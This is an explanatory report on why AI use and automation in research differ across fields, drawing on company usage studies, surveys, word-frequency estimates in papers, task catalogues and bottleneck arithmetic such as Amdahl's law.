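# How unevenly AI automation of research will spread across fields

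## What is being forecast, and why fields might differ

Researchers in every discipline can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read papers, write code, analyse data and draft text. Most of the systems they use are large language models, which learn from text and can write, reason and code on request. A model works as an agent when it uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, without instruction at each one. *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, 2026) describes uses ranging from data analysis to planning and executing entire studies. Some fields use AI in these ways much more than others. Forecasting how automation will spread requires explaining why these differences exist and judging whether they will last.

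Mathematics and clinical medicine lie near opposite ends of the range. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Claude, the company's large language model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. All of this work could be done on computers, without recruiting patients or growing samples.

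If the same model proposed a new heart drug tomorrow, someone would still have to make it, give it to volunteers and wait to see who fell ill. Clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept the common reply to AI optimists that trials, rather than drug discovery, are medicine's bottleneck. A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of the whole process once the other steps are fast.

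A gap like this one can have several causes. AI may be better at one field's tasks than at another's, which sets each field's technical ceiling, the gain it would get if everyone used AI fully. Fields may also have different bottlenecks, steps that take a long time whoever does them. A clinical trial, for example, limits how much a cardiologist gains from using AI but doesn't prevent its use. Fields may also differ in friction, meaning anything other than AI's ability that delays or limits its use, such as rules, habits, distrust or training time. Friction and bottlenecks sometimes overlap, as when a regulator who refuses to consider simulated evidence keeps AI out of drug testing and so keeps the bottleneck in place.

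### Adoption, automation and acceleration

Arguments about AI in science often go wrong by confusing adoption, automation and acceleration. Adoption means researchers in a field use AI in their work, to any extent. Automation means AI does a research task that a person would otherwise do, with little or no help. Acceleration means the field produces findings that hold up at a faster rate, which is different from publishing papers faster.

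In an imaginary hospital department, all twenty researchers use a language model to find papers and polish their prose, so adoption is complete. An agent cleans the data and drafts the results overnight, so automation of those two tasks is well advanced. But the department's main findings come from a trial that follows patients for five years, and AI doesn't shorten it. In the meantime the researchers publish more, mostly further analyses of the same patients. Counting users or papers would show a large change, even though the number of reliable new findings might not change at all.

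Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, compare efforts to raise the output of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the slowdown. Individual researchers still have every reason to want tools that help them publish more. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* makes the same point in its title, that a tool can help careers without helping the field. The reverse could also happen, if a handful of mathematicians used a very strong model to settle famous problems while most of their colleagues used no AI at all.

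Adoption alone is also an ambiguous measure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that access to a tool means little unless we know how many people use it, for how long and for what. They point out that a survey of doctors who "use AI" includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. A field's diffusion curve plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology over time, and usually has an S shape. The curve can therefore flatten out near the top when automation has hardly begun.

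### The stages of a research project

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer a simple way to see why one slow step matters so much. These three economists divide discovery into finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. Their example is a team that wants a small molecule to bind to a malfunctioning protein. The question may come from noticing that no known molecule does so. The idea consists of a family of molecules worth searching and a standard for success. Design yields particular candidates, and testing is the physical measurement of whether they bind. Agrawal and colleagues write the productivity of research, ω, as a product with one factor per stage:

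ω = α × β × γ × δ

The flow of new ideas is then ω × A × S, where A is the stock of existing ideas and S is the number of scientists. If AI made design ten times as productive and changed nothing else, ω would rise tenfold. But if the laboratory could still test only as many candidates as before, most of the new designs would wait in a queue, the productivity of testing per design would fall, and most of the tenfold gain would be lost.

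Waiting time makes the limit plainer, because the durations of successive stages add up. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into steps AI cannot shorten, and let AI make everything else k times as fast. The project as a whole then speeds up by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which can never exceed 1/s. (Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.) If eight of a drug's ten years go into testing and approval, then even instant design cuts the total only from ten years to eight. The formula leaves something out, however. Better designs might mean fewer failed trials, so AI could raise the number of working drugs per decade without shortening any single trial.

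A research project also includes steps outside this scheme, and different frictions affect different steps. Researchers start by choosing a question, and some now consult AI about it. Agrawal and colleagues describe a procedure by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan in which an algorithm alters defendants' mug shots in whatever direction makes release before trial more likely. People then describe what changed, turning the pattern the algorithm found into a hypothesis. The main friction at this stage is trust, because a supervisor or a grant panel has to back a question that a machine helped to choose. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI but not which choices it shaped, which leaves readers with little information to judge by.

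Fields differ most in how they gather data. Pure mathematicians gather hardly any. Biologists wait for cells to grow, astronomers wait for telescope time, and historians may need papers that nobody has scanned. Much of this delay is physical, so faster software doesn't shorten it. Ethics approval and privacy rules add friction in the strict sense where they restrict which records a researcher may give to an outside company's model.

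Analysis, by contrast, happens on a computer in almost every field, and the main obstacle is a lack of skill. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators' offices, that researchers have the tools and the incentives but often lack the expertise and institutional support to use the tools rigorously. A typical mistake is to let test data into a model's training data, which exaggerates the model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues draw a parallel with the microscope. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that people learn by practice to tell a real structure from an artefact of the instrument, and a field takes time to build up that kind of practice.

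Writing is the easiest stage to hand over to AI. Researchers hesitate because of disclosure rules, authorship conventions, and concern about losing their grasp of the material. Aiken et al. (2026) warn that scientists who outsource literature review, data collection, analysis and drafting may lose the familiarity that careful interpretation depends on. Some reluctance may therefore protect the quality of the findings.

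Once a paper is drafted, it goes to review. Many researchers first make it public as a preprint, usually on a server such as arXiv. In peer review, other experts read the paper and advise an editor on whether to publish it. Server moderators and journal editors can both restrict AI-written work, and both depend on human reading time, which does not grow when drafting becomes easier. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a piece in *Science*, describes rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers as a new bottleneck that makes publishing slower and more expensive.

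After a result is published, other researchers still have to believe it and build on it, and in medicine regulators and doctors have to act on it. The proof checker Lean can settle whether a formal proof is correct, but nothing comparable exists for judging an interpretation of the French Revolution or whether a trial's patients resemble the patients a doctor sees. Each discipline's norms about what counts as a result slow this step. Few of those norms are written rules, so they are hard to measure and hard to change by decree.

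### Two positions on how long the gap will last

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life* lists the steps in their account: inventors find new methods, developers build products, people and firms choose to use them, and processes, organisations, laws and norms change to support that use. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* include learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms among these limits, and use the electrification of factories as an analogy. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities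 advance rapidly. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies similar reasoning to research and expects a repeat of the "productivity paradox", in which a celebrated technology has no visible effect on output for years.

The opposing view is that competition will spread AI without anyone having to persuade slow institutions, because faster ones can replace them. A researcher who gets in a week what takes a colleague a year will publish first and win the grant and the job. The colleague has to copy the method or fall behind. Students move to laboratories that let them use the best tools, and departments that hold out lose people to those that don't. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) calls the end of this process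 Schumpeterian displacement, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new firms driving out old ones. Some academics already tell their colleagues that they have a duty to use AI. The reading list *Institutional & Societal Implications* summarizes one essay by Kustov as holding that not using AI is malpractice. The heads of AI companies go further. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on a "new Renaissance" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. Agrawal and colleagues observe that these people are closest to the technology and also raise money on its promise.

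Distinguishing the adoption of AI from the acceleration of research resolves part of this dispute. Rivalry is a strong reason to expect fast adoption, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree, calling the professional incentives to use AI "overwhelming" in their letter. It is a much weaker reason to expect acceleration. In their guide, they name scientific research as a domain where competition turns gains from AI into an arms race with little benefit to society. It is still disputed whether rivalry affects institutions as well as individuals. Laboratories can lose to one another, but a national drug regulator has no domestic competitor, and a prestigious journal can reject AI-written papers for a long time before anyone stops wanting to publish in it.

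### Why AI research is the special case

AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, may escape many of these limits. Most of the work is code, and the companies that build the strongest models have access to them first. An engineer who wants to test a training method needs computing power and a manager's approval, but seldom needs approval from a journal. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told an audience of machine-learning researchers that their community was the first to face the question of how to adapt.

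Progress in AI R&D also changes the outlook for every other field. Agrawal and colleagues call AI a "general purpose meta-technology", a technology for developing new technologies. If AI speeds up AI research, chemists and historians get better tools without doing anything themselves, and the limit on what AI can technically do rises in every field at once. A forecast for medicine or history therefore includes a forecast for AI R&D, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

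Defenders of the slow view see the automation of AI research as the most likely way for their account to fail. Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. The 2025 guide argues that even then the outside bottlenecks would survive, because an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. It concedes in a footnote, however, that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. AI R&D also has its own bottlenecks, including computing power and energy.

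Better AI tools can widen the gap between fields even if every field gets them. Suppose AI goes from doubling the speed of the steps it can help with to multiplying it by 20. By the formula above, the overall speed-up rises from about 1.9 times to 10.3 times in a field where those steps take up 95% of a project's time, but only from 1.11 times to 1.23 times where they take up 20%. Rapid progress in AI research would therefore at first widen the gap between mathematics and medicine. To narrow it, AI would have to shorten the steps it couldn't speed up before, for example by replacing some tests on people with simulations, and that would depend on regulators as much as on the quality of the simulations.

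## Who uses AI in research now, field by field

Between September and November 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use AI, using records from their own products. Earlier estimates relied mostly on publications, citations and patents, which appear long after the work is done. An AI company can see scientists' questions the day they ask them, but only those they ask its own models.

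The most detailed breakdown by field comes from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of about 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 128,914 of these were on Claude's general chat and office tools and 78,135 were on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model label the transcripts and kept only the labels. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, one classifier identified the scientific research sessions, and a second assigned each one a field, a subfield and a task from SciNet, a catalogue with 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. The team could then compare each field's share of sessions with its share of the world's researchers.

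In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. They compared seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics, and physics. The study has no separate category for medicine, the social sciences or the humanities. In a survey described by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西, 2026) in *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 251 participants also estimated what AI does for them.

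Google's study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026), has the widest range of sources. The researchers started with about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's language model, and picked out the scientific ones by removing leisure and homework, keeping the occupations in which research is concentrated, and running a further classifier. They also used an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, built for jobs such as predicting protein structures or the weather, and a survey of more than 600 scientists.

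### Which fields use it most

Computer science has 4.3% of the world's researchers but 32.7% of Claude Code research sessions, about 7.6 times its share of researchers. Its share of sessions on ordinary Claude is 11.9%, or 2.8 times its share of researchers. Use is even more concentrated in artificial intelligence and machine learning, a subfield with 1.2% of researchers but 5.0% of Claude sessions and 15.2% of Claude Code sessions. These sessions all come from personal subscriptions, so people who study AI are among its heaviest users even without counting AI companies' internal work.

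Medicine has the third-largest share of Claude research sessions, 7.7%, behind computer science and engineering. But it has so many researchers that its use per person is low, which PyTorchKR links to the time they spend with patients. Chemistry, with its laboratory work, also has a smaller share of sessions than of researchers, while mathematics, statistics and the social sciences have a larger one on ordinary Claude. The humanities and the social sciences other than economics have lower shares on Claude Code than on ordinary Claude.

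Much of the variation in AI use across fields reflects how many researchers each field has. The correlation between a field's share of researchers and its share of sessions, both on a logarithmic scale, is 0.79 for Claude and 0.62 for Claude Code. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation associated with headcount, which is roughly 62% for Claude and 38% for Claude Code. Fields therefore differ much more in their use of agents that run code than in their use of a chatbot.

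AI use varies by subfield, which complicates any ranking of whole disciplines. Researchers in computational biology, computational neuroscience and computational linguistics all use Claude heavily, regardless of how much the rest of their discipline does. A biologist who works on sequence data probably uses AI more like a statistician than like a colleague who grows cells. Robotics is a partial exception, since its researchers work with physical machines and still rank high.

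Everyone in the OpenAI study had signed up to use ChatGPT, so it can't show what share of physicists or biologists use AI. It does show how expectations differed by field. Participants imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how long it would take with AI. In mathematics and statistics, 31% expected it within three years, compared with 28% in computing and 10% in engineering. But about 250 people answered. If they had been split evenly among seven fields, 31% would be eleven people and 10% about four, so the order of the fields is suggestive at best.

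Google's study contrasts computational work, which AI speeds up, with physical experiments, where 41% of the surveyed scientists already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu on the "lot of heterogeneity" in how easily researchers can check a model's output. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

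All three studies are consistent with researchers using AI most for work done on a computer, but they agree less on what that work is.

### What researchers use it for

Anthropic compared the share of sessions for each kind of work with the share of research time it normally takes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and PyTorchKR give these figures for four of the eight categories:

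| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The times in the table are estimates, because they come from SciNet, which was built with a language model. The gap for data gathering is still large enough to take seriously. Data gathering takes up more research time than any other category in the table but accounts for less than an eighth of the sessions, presumably because so much of it is physical. Fields that spend more of their time collecting samples therefore have less use for a chatbot.

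Analysis is the most common use in Anthropic's sample, but in OpenAI's, reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%. In an earlier OpenAI report, which Axios covered in January in *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing, and the smallest share used it for analysis and calculation.

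Part of this disagreement is probably real, because people who mainly want to run code may choose a different product from people who mainly want to edit prose. But some of it comes from how each study counted use. Liao and colleagues averaged over scientists, so a person who sent fifty messages counts as much as one who sent five thousand. Anthropic counted sessions, which gives more weight to heavy users, who may well be those with data to analyse.

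The figures for idea generation differ even more, but they measure different things. OpenAI found that 68% of scientists on its plan had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, while Anthropic put idea generation at 4.2% of Claude sessions. OpenAI counted anyone who had sent at least three such messages, and its participants averaged about 320 messages each, so a scientist could qualify with less than 1% of their messages. Anthropic also suggests that some idea generation may be hidden in sessions with another label. Most scientists on the OpenAI plan have tried AI for ideas, but this remains a small part of their use.

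When scientists discuss research ideas with ChatGPT, they usually bring an idea or a specific problem themselves. In about 36% of the idea-related messages in OpenAI's data, the person asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea. In 35% they supplied a specific problem to work on, and in 23% they asked for research questions.

None of this is automation in the strict sense. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. Autonomy also varies by product. Claude Science, Anthropic's version of Claude for researchers, has been in beta since the end of June 2026. In biology and biomedicine, 73.3% of Claude Science sessions involved a high degree of AI autonomy, against 23.7% on ordinary Claude, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific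 output by up to 16 times* (2026). Biologists who choose a specialist product are surely not typical, but the comparison suggests that a field can have low use overall and a small group who already delegate a great deal.

Scientists report that AI saves them a lot of time. Google's respondents said they save just under 7 hours a week and spend most of it on more research. OpenAI's respondents estimated that they work about 1.9 times as fast with AI for output of the same quality, ranging from 2.83 times for research software to 1.35 times for administration. The two averages are consistent if AI speeds up only part of the week's work. At 1.9 times the speed, each hour of work with AI saves 0.9 hours, so a saving of 7 hours implies about 8 hours a week of AI-assisted work.

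Checking AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. In OpenAI's survey, 45.4% named the time spent checking and correcting as a difficulty, more than named any other. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The reported savings are also guesses. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, Xu (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn at the University of Louisville has doubts about them. Glynn thinks people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge theirs even worse.

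### What company records miss

Each company has usage data only for its own product. If a mathematician uses ChatGPT for proofs and Claude for code, each company's dataset shows only part of that use, and nobody can combine the datasets. If a field prefers one company's model, its AI use will look higher in that company's study than in another's.

Anthropic's sample also leaves out institutional accounts, which could partly explain the low figure for medicine. A hospital that forbids its staff to paste patient records into a personal chatbot may buy them secure accounts instead, and their sessions would be missing from the sample. The Claude Code sample also excludes automated calls. If a political scientist used a script to have the model label 50,000 speeches, that work would not be counted, even though it is closer to automation than most of what the study includes. Geography may matter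 too, since a field whose researchers are concentrated in countries where Claude isn't sold would look under-represented however much they use other models.

A bigger omission from chatbot logs is specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues found that surveyed scientists use these about as much as coding assistants. They use language models for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and classifications within a domain. A structural biologist may depend on AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and hardly ever use a chatbot. Chatbot logs will therefore tend to understate AI use in biology, chemistry and weather science compared with computer science. I don't expect this to close the gap between fields in the use of coding agents, but it means we can't safely conclude from Anthropic's figures that chemists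 use little AI.

The way these surveys recruited people biases some results more than others. OpenAI's participants applied to join, Google recruited its respondents through online panels, and the 528 scientists in Anthropic's accompanying survey were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. Of OpenAI's respondents, 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but we can infer little from this about scientists who never applied. The finding that the same people gain more in coding than in administration is more reliable, because enthusiasm would inflate both reported gains.

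The classifier also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested it on 5,000 synthetic transcripts with known answers, it identified the right field 83% of the time, the right subfield 74% and the right task 69%. Half of those transcripts contained wording from the label itself, and on the other half, task accuracy was 64%. Accuracy may be lower still on real conversations.

Errors of this size need not undermine the main result. If the 17% of wrong field labels were scattered evenly over the other 33 fields, a field with 39% of the true sessions would appear to have 32.7%, and a field with 0.2% would appear to have nearly 0.7%. Random errors therefore make fields look more alike than they are. Systematic errors are a greater worry. For instance, the classifier might have labelled a biologist's image-analysis script as computer science. Anthropic's team meant to classify sessions by research topic,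 not by tool, and its correlations moved by no more than 0.04 when it kept only high-confidence labels. Nobody could check OpenAI's classifications by hand, because the team did not read the messages. Outside researchers raised this limitation in *Nature*'s coverage of the study, which Xu summarises.

### Traces in the text of papers

AI use can also be estimated from what researchers publish, without the companies' records. Language models favour certain words, such as "delve", "underscore" and "showcase". These words became much more common in abstracts after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and no new discovery explains the increase. The excess across thousands of papers gives an estimate of AI use, though a single "delve" doesn't prove that its author used AI.

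Suppose a word appears in a fraction h of abstracts that people write alone and a fraction m of abstracts that a model has revised. If a share a of all abstracts has gone through a model, the word should appear in a fraction

f = (1 − a)h + a·m

of them, which rearranges to

a = (f − h) / (m − h)

Researchers can measure h in papers from before ChatGPT and estimate m by having a model rewrite old abstracts. If the word used to appear in 1% of abstracts (h), appears in 11% of rewritten ones (m) and now appears in 3%, then a is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. In practice, researchers combine many words because a single word may become popular for other reasons.

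Liang, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied a method of this kind to about 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. They estimated that model-modified text reached 22% in computer science, but at most 9% in mathematics and in the Nature family of journals. Kobak, González-Márquez, Horvát and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, projected each word's earlier trend forward and counted the abstracts in excess of it, which avoided the need to estimate m. Because an abstract can pass through a model without picking up any of the marked words, this method gives a lower bound, which was 13.5% for biomedical abstracts in 2024 and reached 40% in some groups of papers.

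These estimates are for 2024, two years and several generations of models ago, and the method gets harder to use over time. Newer models overuse different words, and authors who have read that "delve" is a sign of AI take it out. People may also pick up the models' vocabulary in their own writing. A falling count of marked words could mean that researchers are using AI less, or only that their use is harder to detect.

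In 2024, mathematics papers carried few traces of AI. By September 2026, AI had solved a few of the field's open problems, as Hall notes, and mathematicians were using Claude more than would be expected from their numbers. Some of the difference is change over those two years, but word counts also miss some uses of AI because they detect only help with prose. A mathematician who has a model find the key lemma and then writes up the proof himself leaves no such traces, while biomedical authors who use AI only to polish their English leave many.

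### Asking researchers directly

Surveys can reach people who don't use AI, as well as the humanities scholars missing from OpenAI's seven fields. Andersen, Degn, Fishberg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in the research process*, invited researchers at all Danish universities to answer questions about 32 possible uses, and 2,534 replied. Researchers in technical and quantitative fields used AI only slightly more than the rest. The answers date from early 2024, when AI mostly meant chatbots, which help historians edit their writing about as much as they help engineers.

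The use of coding agents varies much more across disciplines. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The rate for coding agents was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists, 6% in public health and in communication, and 4% in education. All the respondents do quantitative research, so the tenfold range cannot arise simply because some fields have data and others don't. Economists may write more code, or have more colleagues who can show them how to set up an agent.

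Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used agents weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career stage. The Danish survey found no significant gender difference in overall AI use.

Findings on how social scientists use AI also depend on which researchers are surveyed. In Anthropic's sample, the most common use was writing code for data analysis, and only a third of AI users had ever drafted prose with it. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz, Stuhler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed authors from 50 sociology journals and found that they used AI mainly for writing tasks such as editing, summarising and translating. Anthropic had recruited quantitative researchers by offering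 access to Claude, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The sociologists also felt little pressure from their institutions or their field to adopt AI.

A count based on public code gives much lower rates. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) looked at scientists whose profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, link to their entries in ORCID, a registry of researchers. About 2.1% of them were using Claude Code in February 2026. Rates were highest among economists and social scientists, at up to 3.4%, which is about a tenth of the rate economists reported to Anthropic in the same months. Volunteers for an AI study are keener on AI than most researchers, and a public count misses private code, so the true rate is probably somewhere between the two. Economists rank near the top in both sources.

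Yang's ranking seems inconsistent with Anthropic's logs, where computer science dominates. One possible explanation is that Yang counted people while Anthropic counted sessions, and a computer scientist who uses an agent may use it all day. Computer scientists with public profiles may also prefer other companies' agents.

The level of use in early 2026 is uncertain, but it has risen quickly since. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 40% of the social scientists it surveyed were regular users in October, double the March figure. The study also included a randomised trial that gave 400 researchers who did not yet use coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code. If the October figure includes these researchers, the trial may have caused some of the increase.

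The trial gives a rough idea of how much of the gap between users and non-users is due to access. Researchers with the free agent were more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% against 25%), for analysis (42% against 35%) and for testing whether results held up under other assumptions (39% against 28%). More than half of those with the agent still did not use AI for analysis, so something other than price and sign-up evidently held most of them back. After six months, the group with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

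## How much of each field's work AI could do

More than half of the social scientists who received a free coding agent still did their analysis without AI. How much they missed depends on how much of that work an agent could have done. To estimate this, economists list the tasks researchers in a field do, estimate the hours each task takes, score how much of it AI could take over, and add up the hours.

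Suppose a chemistry group spends 40 of every 100 research hours at the bench, 35 on analysis and 25 on writing. If AI can do none of the bench work, 60% of the analysis and 40% of the writing, it saves 21 + 10 = 31 hours. The group then needs only 69 hours to get the same results, so it could produce about 1.45 times as much in 100 hours. That is its technical ceiling with AI of that ability. Friction can keep actual output lower without changing the ceiling.

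### A catalogue of research tasks

Anthropic's November 2026 report takes its tasks from SciNet, which Cristian Alamos built with Lukas Althoff, one of the report's lead authors. They modelled it on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. According to SciNet's documentation, its structure comes from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, and language models write task statements at each level, from fields to subfields to topics. In the version Anthropic used, the 7,262 tasks are divided into 90,583 steps, according to PyTorchKR. Each task has an estimate of the hours researchers spend on it in a year, a note of any regulations, and a rating of how well it suits reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding successful attempts.

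The builders checked the catalogue against O\*NET, several thousand papers, and laboratory procedures from protocols.io, where scientists share step-by-step methods. These checks can catch missing or invented tasks, but they are probably worse at catching errors in the hours, because papers rarely record how long each step took. Any error in the hours leads directly to an error in the ceiling.

According to SciNet's estimates, researchers spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, reviewing and other work outside research proper. Anthropic excludes this work from its headline result, that AI could now take over 38% of research hours in the median case. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), translates the 38% into nearly two days of a five-day week. But a scientist with a 45-hour week would spend only about 16 hours on research, and AI could take over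 about six of them.

To score the tasks, Anthropic had a language model compare them in pairs and pick the one AI does better. A task gains points for each win and drops points for each loss, much as chess players do in the Elo rating system. Plotting data and running statistical tests ranked near the top, while purifying mixtures in a laboratory and conducting field surveys ranked near the bottom.

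This ranking orders the tasks but doesn't measure how many hours AI would save on each. To estimate that, Anthropic used its survey of 528 scientists, which had five levels of AI involvement, from no use to full automation. The team counted these levels as saving 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours and matched them to the tasks by score. Most respondents work in the life and health sciences, so the estimate for a historian's tasks depends heavily on what biologists have seen AI do.

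### Why AI is better at some fields' tasks

The scores correlate most strongly, at 0.78, with how well a task suits reinforcement learning. Tasks that suit it have results that a computer can check or simulate quickly, so a model can attempt them many times in training. Purely mental tasks also tend to score well (0.69) and physical ones badly (−0.57).

Agrawal and colleagues explain the differences another way, borrowing Ethan Mollick's term "jagged frontier" for how AI can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks no harder to a person. In their account, AI is strongest in fields with plenty of data, such as much of biology, and weaker in physics, where the anomalies that prompt new theories are scarce. It also helps more with designing candidates, as AlphaFold does, than with finding questions. They expect AI to struggle to match human judgement for perhaps ten years, especially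 where data are sparse.

Mathematics fits this account badly. A famous conjecture comes with no large set of similar solved cases, yet Alpöge and Claude produced their Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, eight months after Agrawal and colleagues' paper appeared. But mathematical results are easy to check, which favours the explanation from reinforcement learning. Zitnik (2026) draws the same contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and program search, AI can generate and score huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, and this has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. Each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI may therefore have plenty of biological data and still get poor feedback on its new ideas.

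AI can also replace scientists' methods of calculation, which a list of human tasks doesn't capture well. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collects 2,507 direct comparisons between AI and older methods from papers published between 2000 and early 2025. Each compares the methods' accuracy and use of computation on the same problem. Compared with traditional statistics, AI was more accurate but used more computation in 59.6% of cases, and was less accurate despite using more in 23.6%. On average it used about ten times as much. Compared with scientific computing, meaning simulations and numerical solvers, AI was more accurate and used less computation in 41.1% of cases, and used less but was also less accurate in another 44.8%. The average reduction in computation was about 614-fold. In one case, a neural network estimated the properties of gravitational waves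 about 10,000 times faster than the usual method, with an average error of 22% instead of 18%.

AI's advantage varies by field partly because fields start from different methods. A climate scientist whose simulation takes weeks can gain a lot from a faster substitute, but a medical researcher whose regression runs in a second has little computing time to save. AI was both more accurate and faster to run in 38.3% of comparisons in earth and space sciences, but in only 8.0% in the life sciences, where the alternative is nearly always a statistical method.

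The starting method explains only part of the difference, though. Earth and space sciences and the physical modelling sciences have almost the same mix of older methods, about 55% statistics and 45% scientific computing, but AI won on both counts in only 21.7% of the physical modelling comparisons. Manso and colleagues suggest that some fields have problems whose structure is easier for neural networks to learn, such as smooth patterns across space and time. Their figures may overstate AI's advantage, since researchers often publish such comparisons to promote a new AI method. The figures are also probably out of date. From 2020 to 2024, AI beat scientific computing on both counts in 49.5% of cases, up from 30.5% in the previous four years.

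### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, from the introduction, can also be written in terms of the share of work that AI speeds up. If a share p becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. In agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, 38% to 41% of research hours go into physical work, by the figures 新智元 gives, against about 4% in most other fields. The table shows what the formula gives for the two kinds of field if AI speeds up everything except the physical work.

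| Speed-up of non-physical work | Field with 40% physical work | Field with 4% physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| 10 times | 2.17 | 7.35 |
| 100 times | 2.46 | 20.16 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 25.00 |

A laboratory field gets most of its possible gain from the first tenfold speed-up of its desk work. A hundredfold speed-up adds little more, because bench work already takes up most of the remaining time. The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. Agrawal and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist Chad Jones that unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%, as the formula gives for p = 1/3.

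### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic combined the task scores with an economic model to estimate how much more each field could produce on the same budget. The first scenario assumes AI's present abilities and wide adoption. In the second, AI takes over three quarters of all non-physical work, and in the third it takes over all of it. 新智元 and Radar Digital report these multiples of current output:

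| Field | Present abilities | Three quarters of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | about 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

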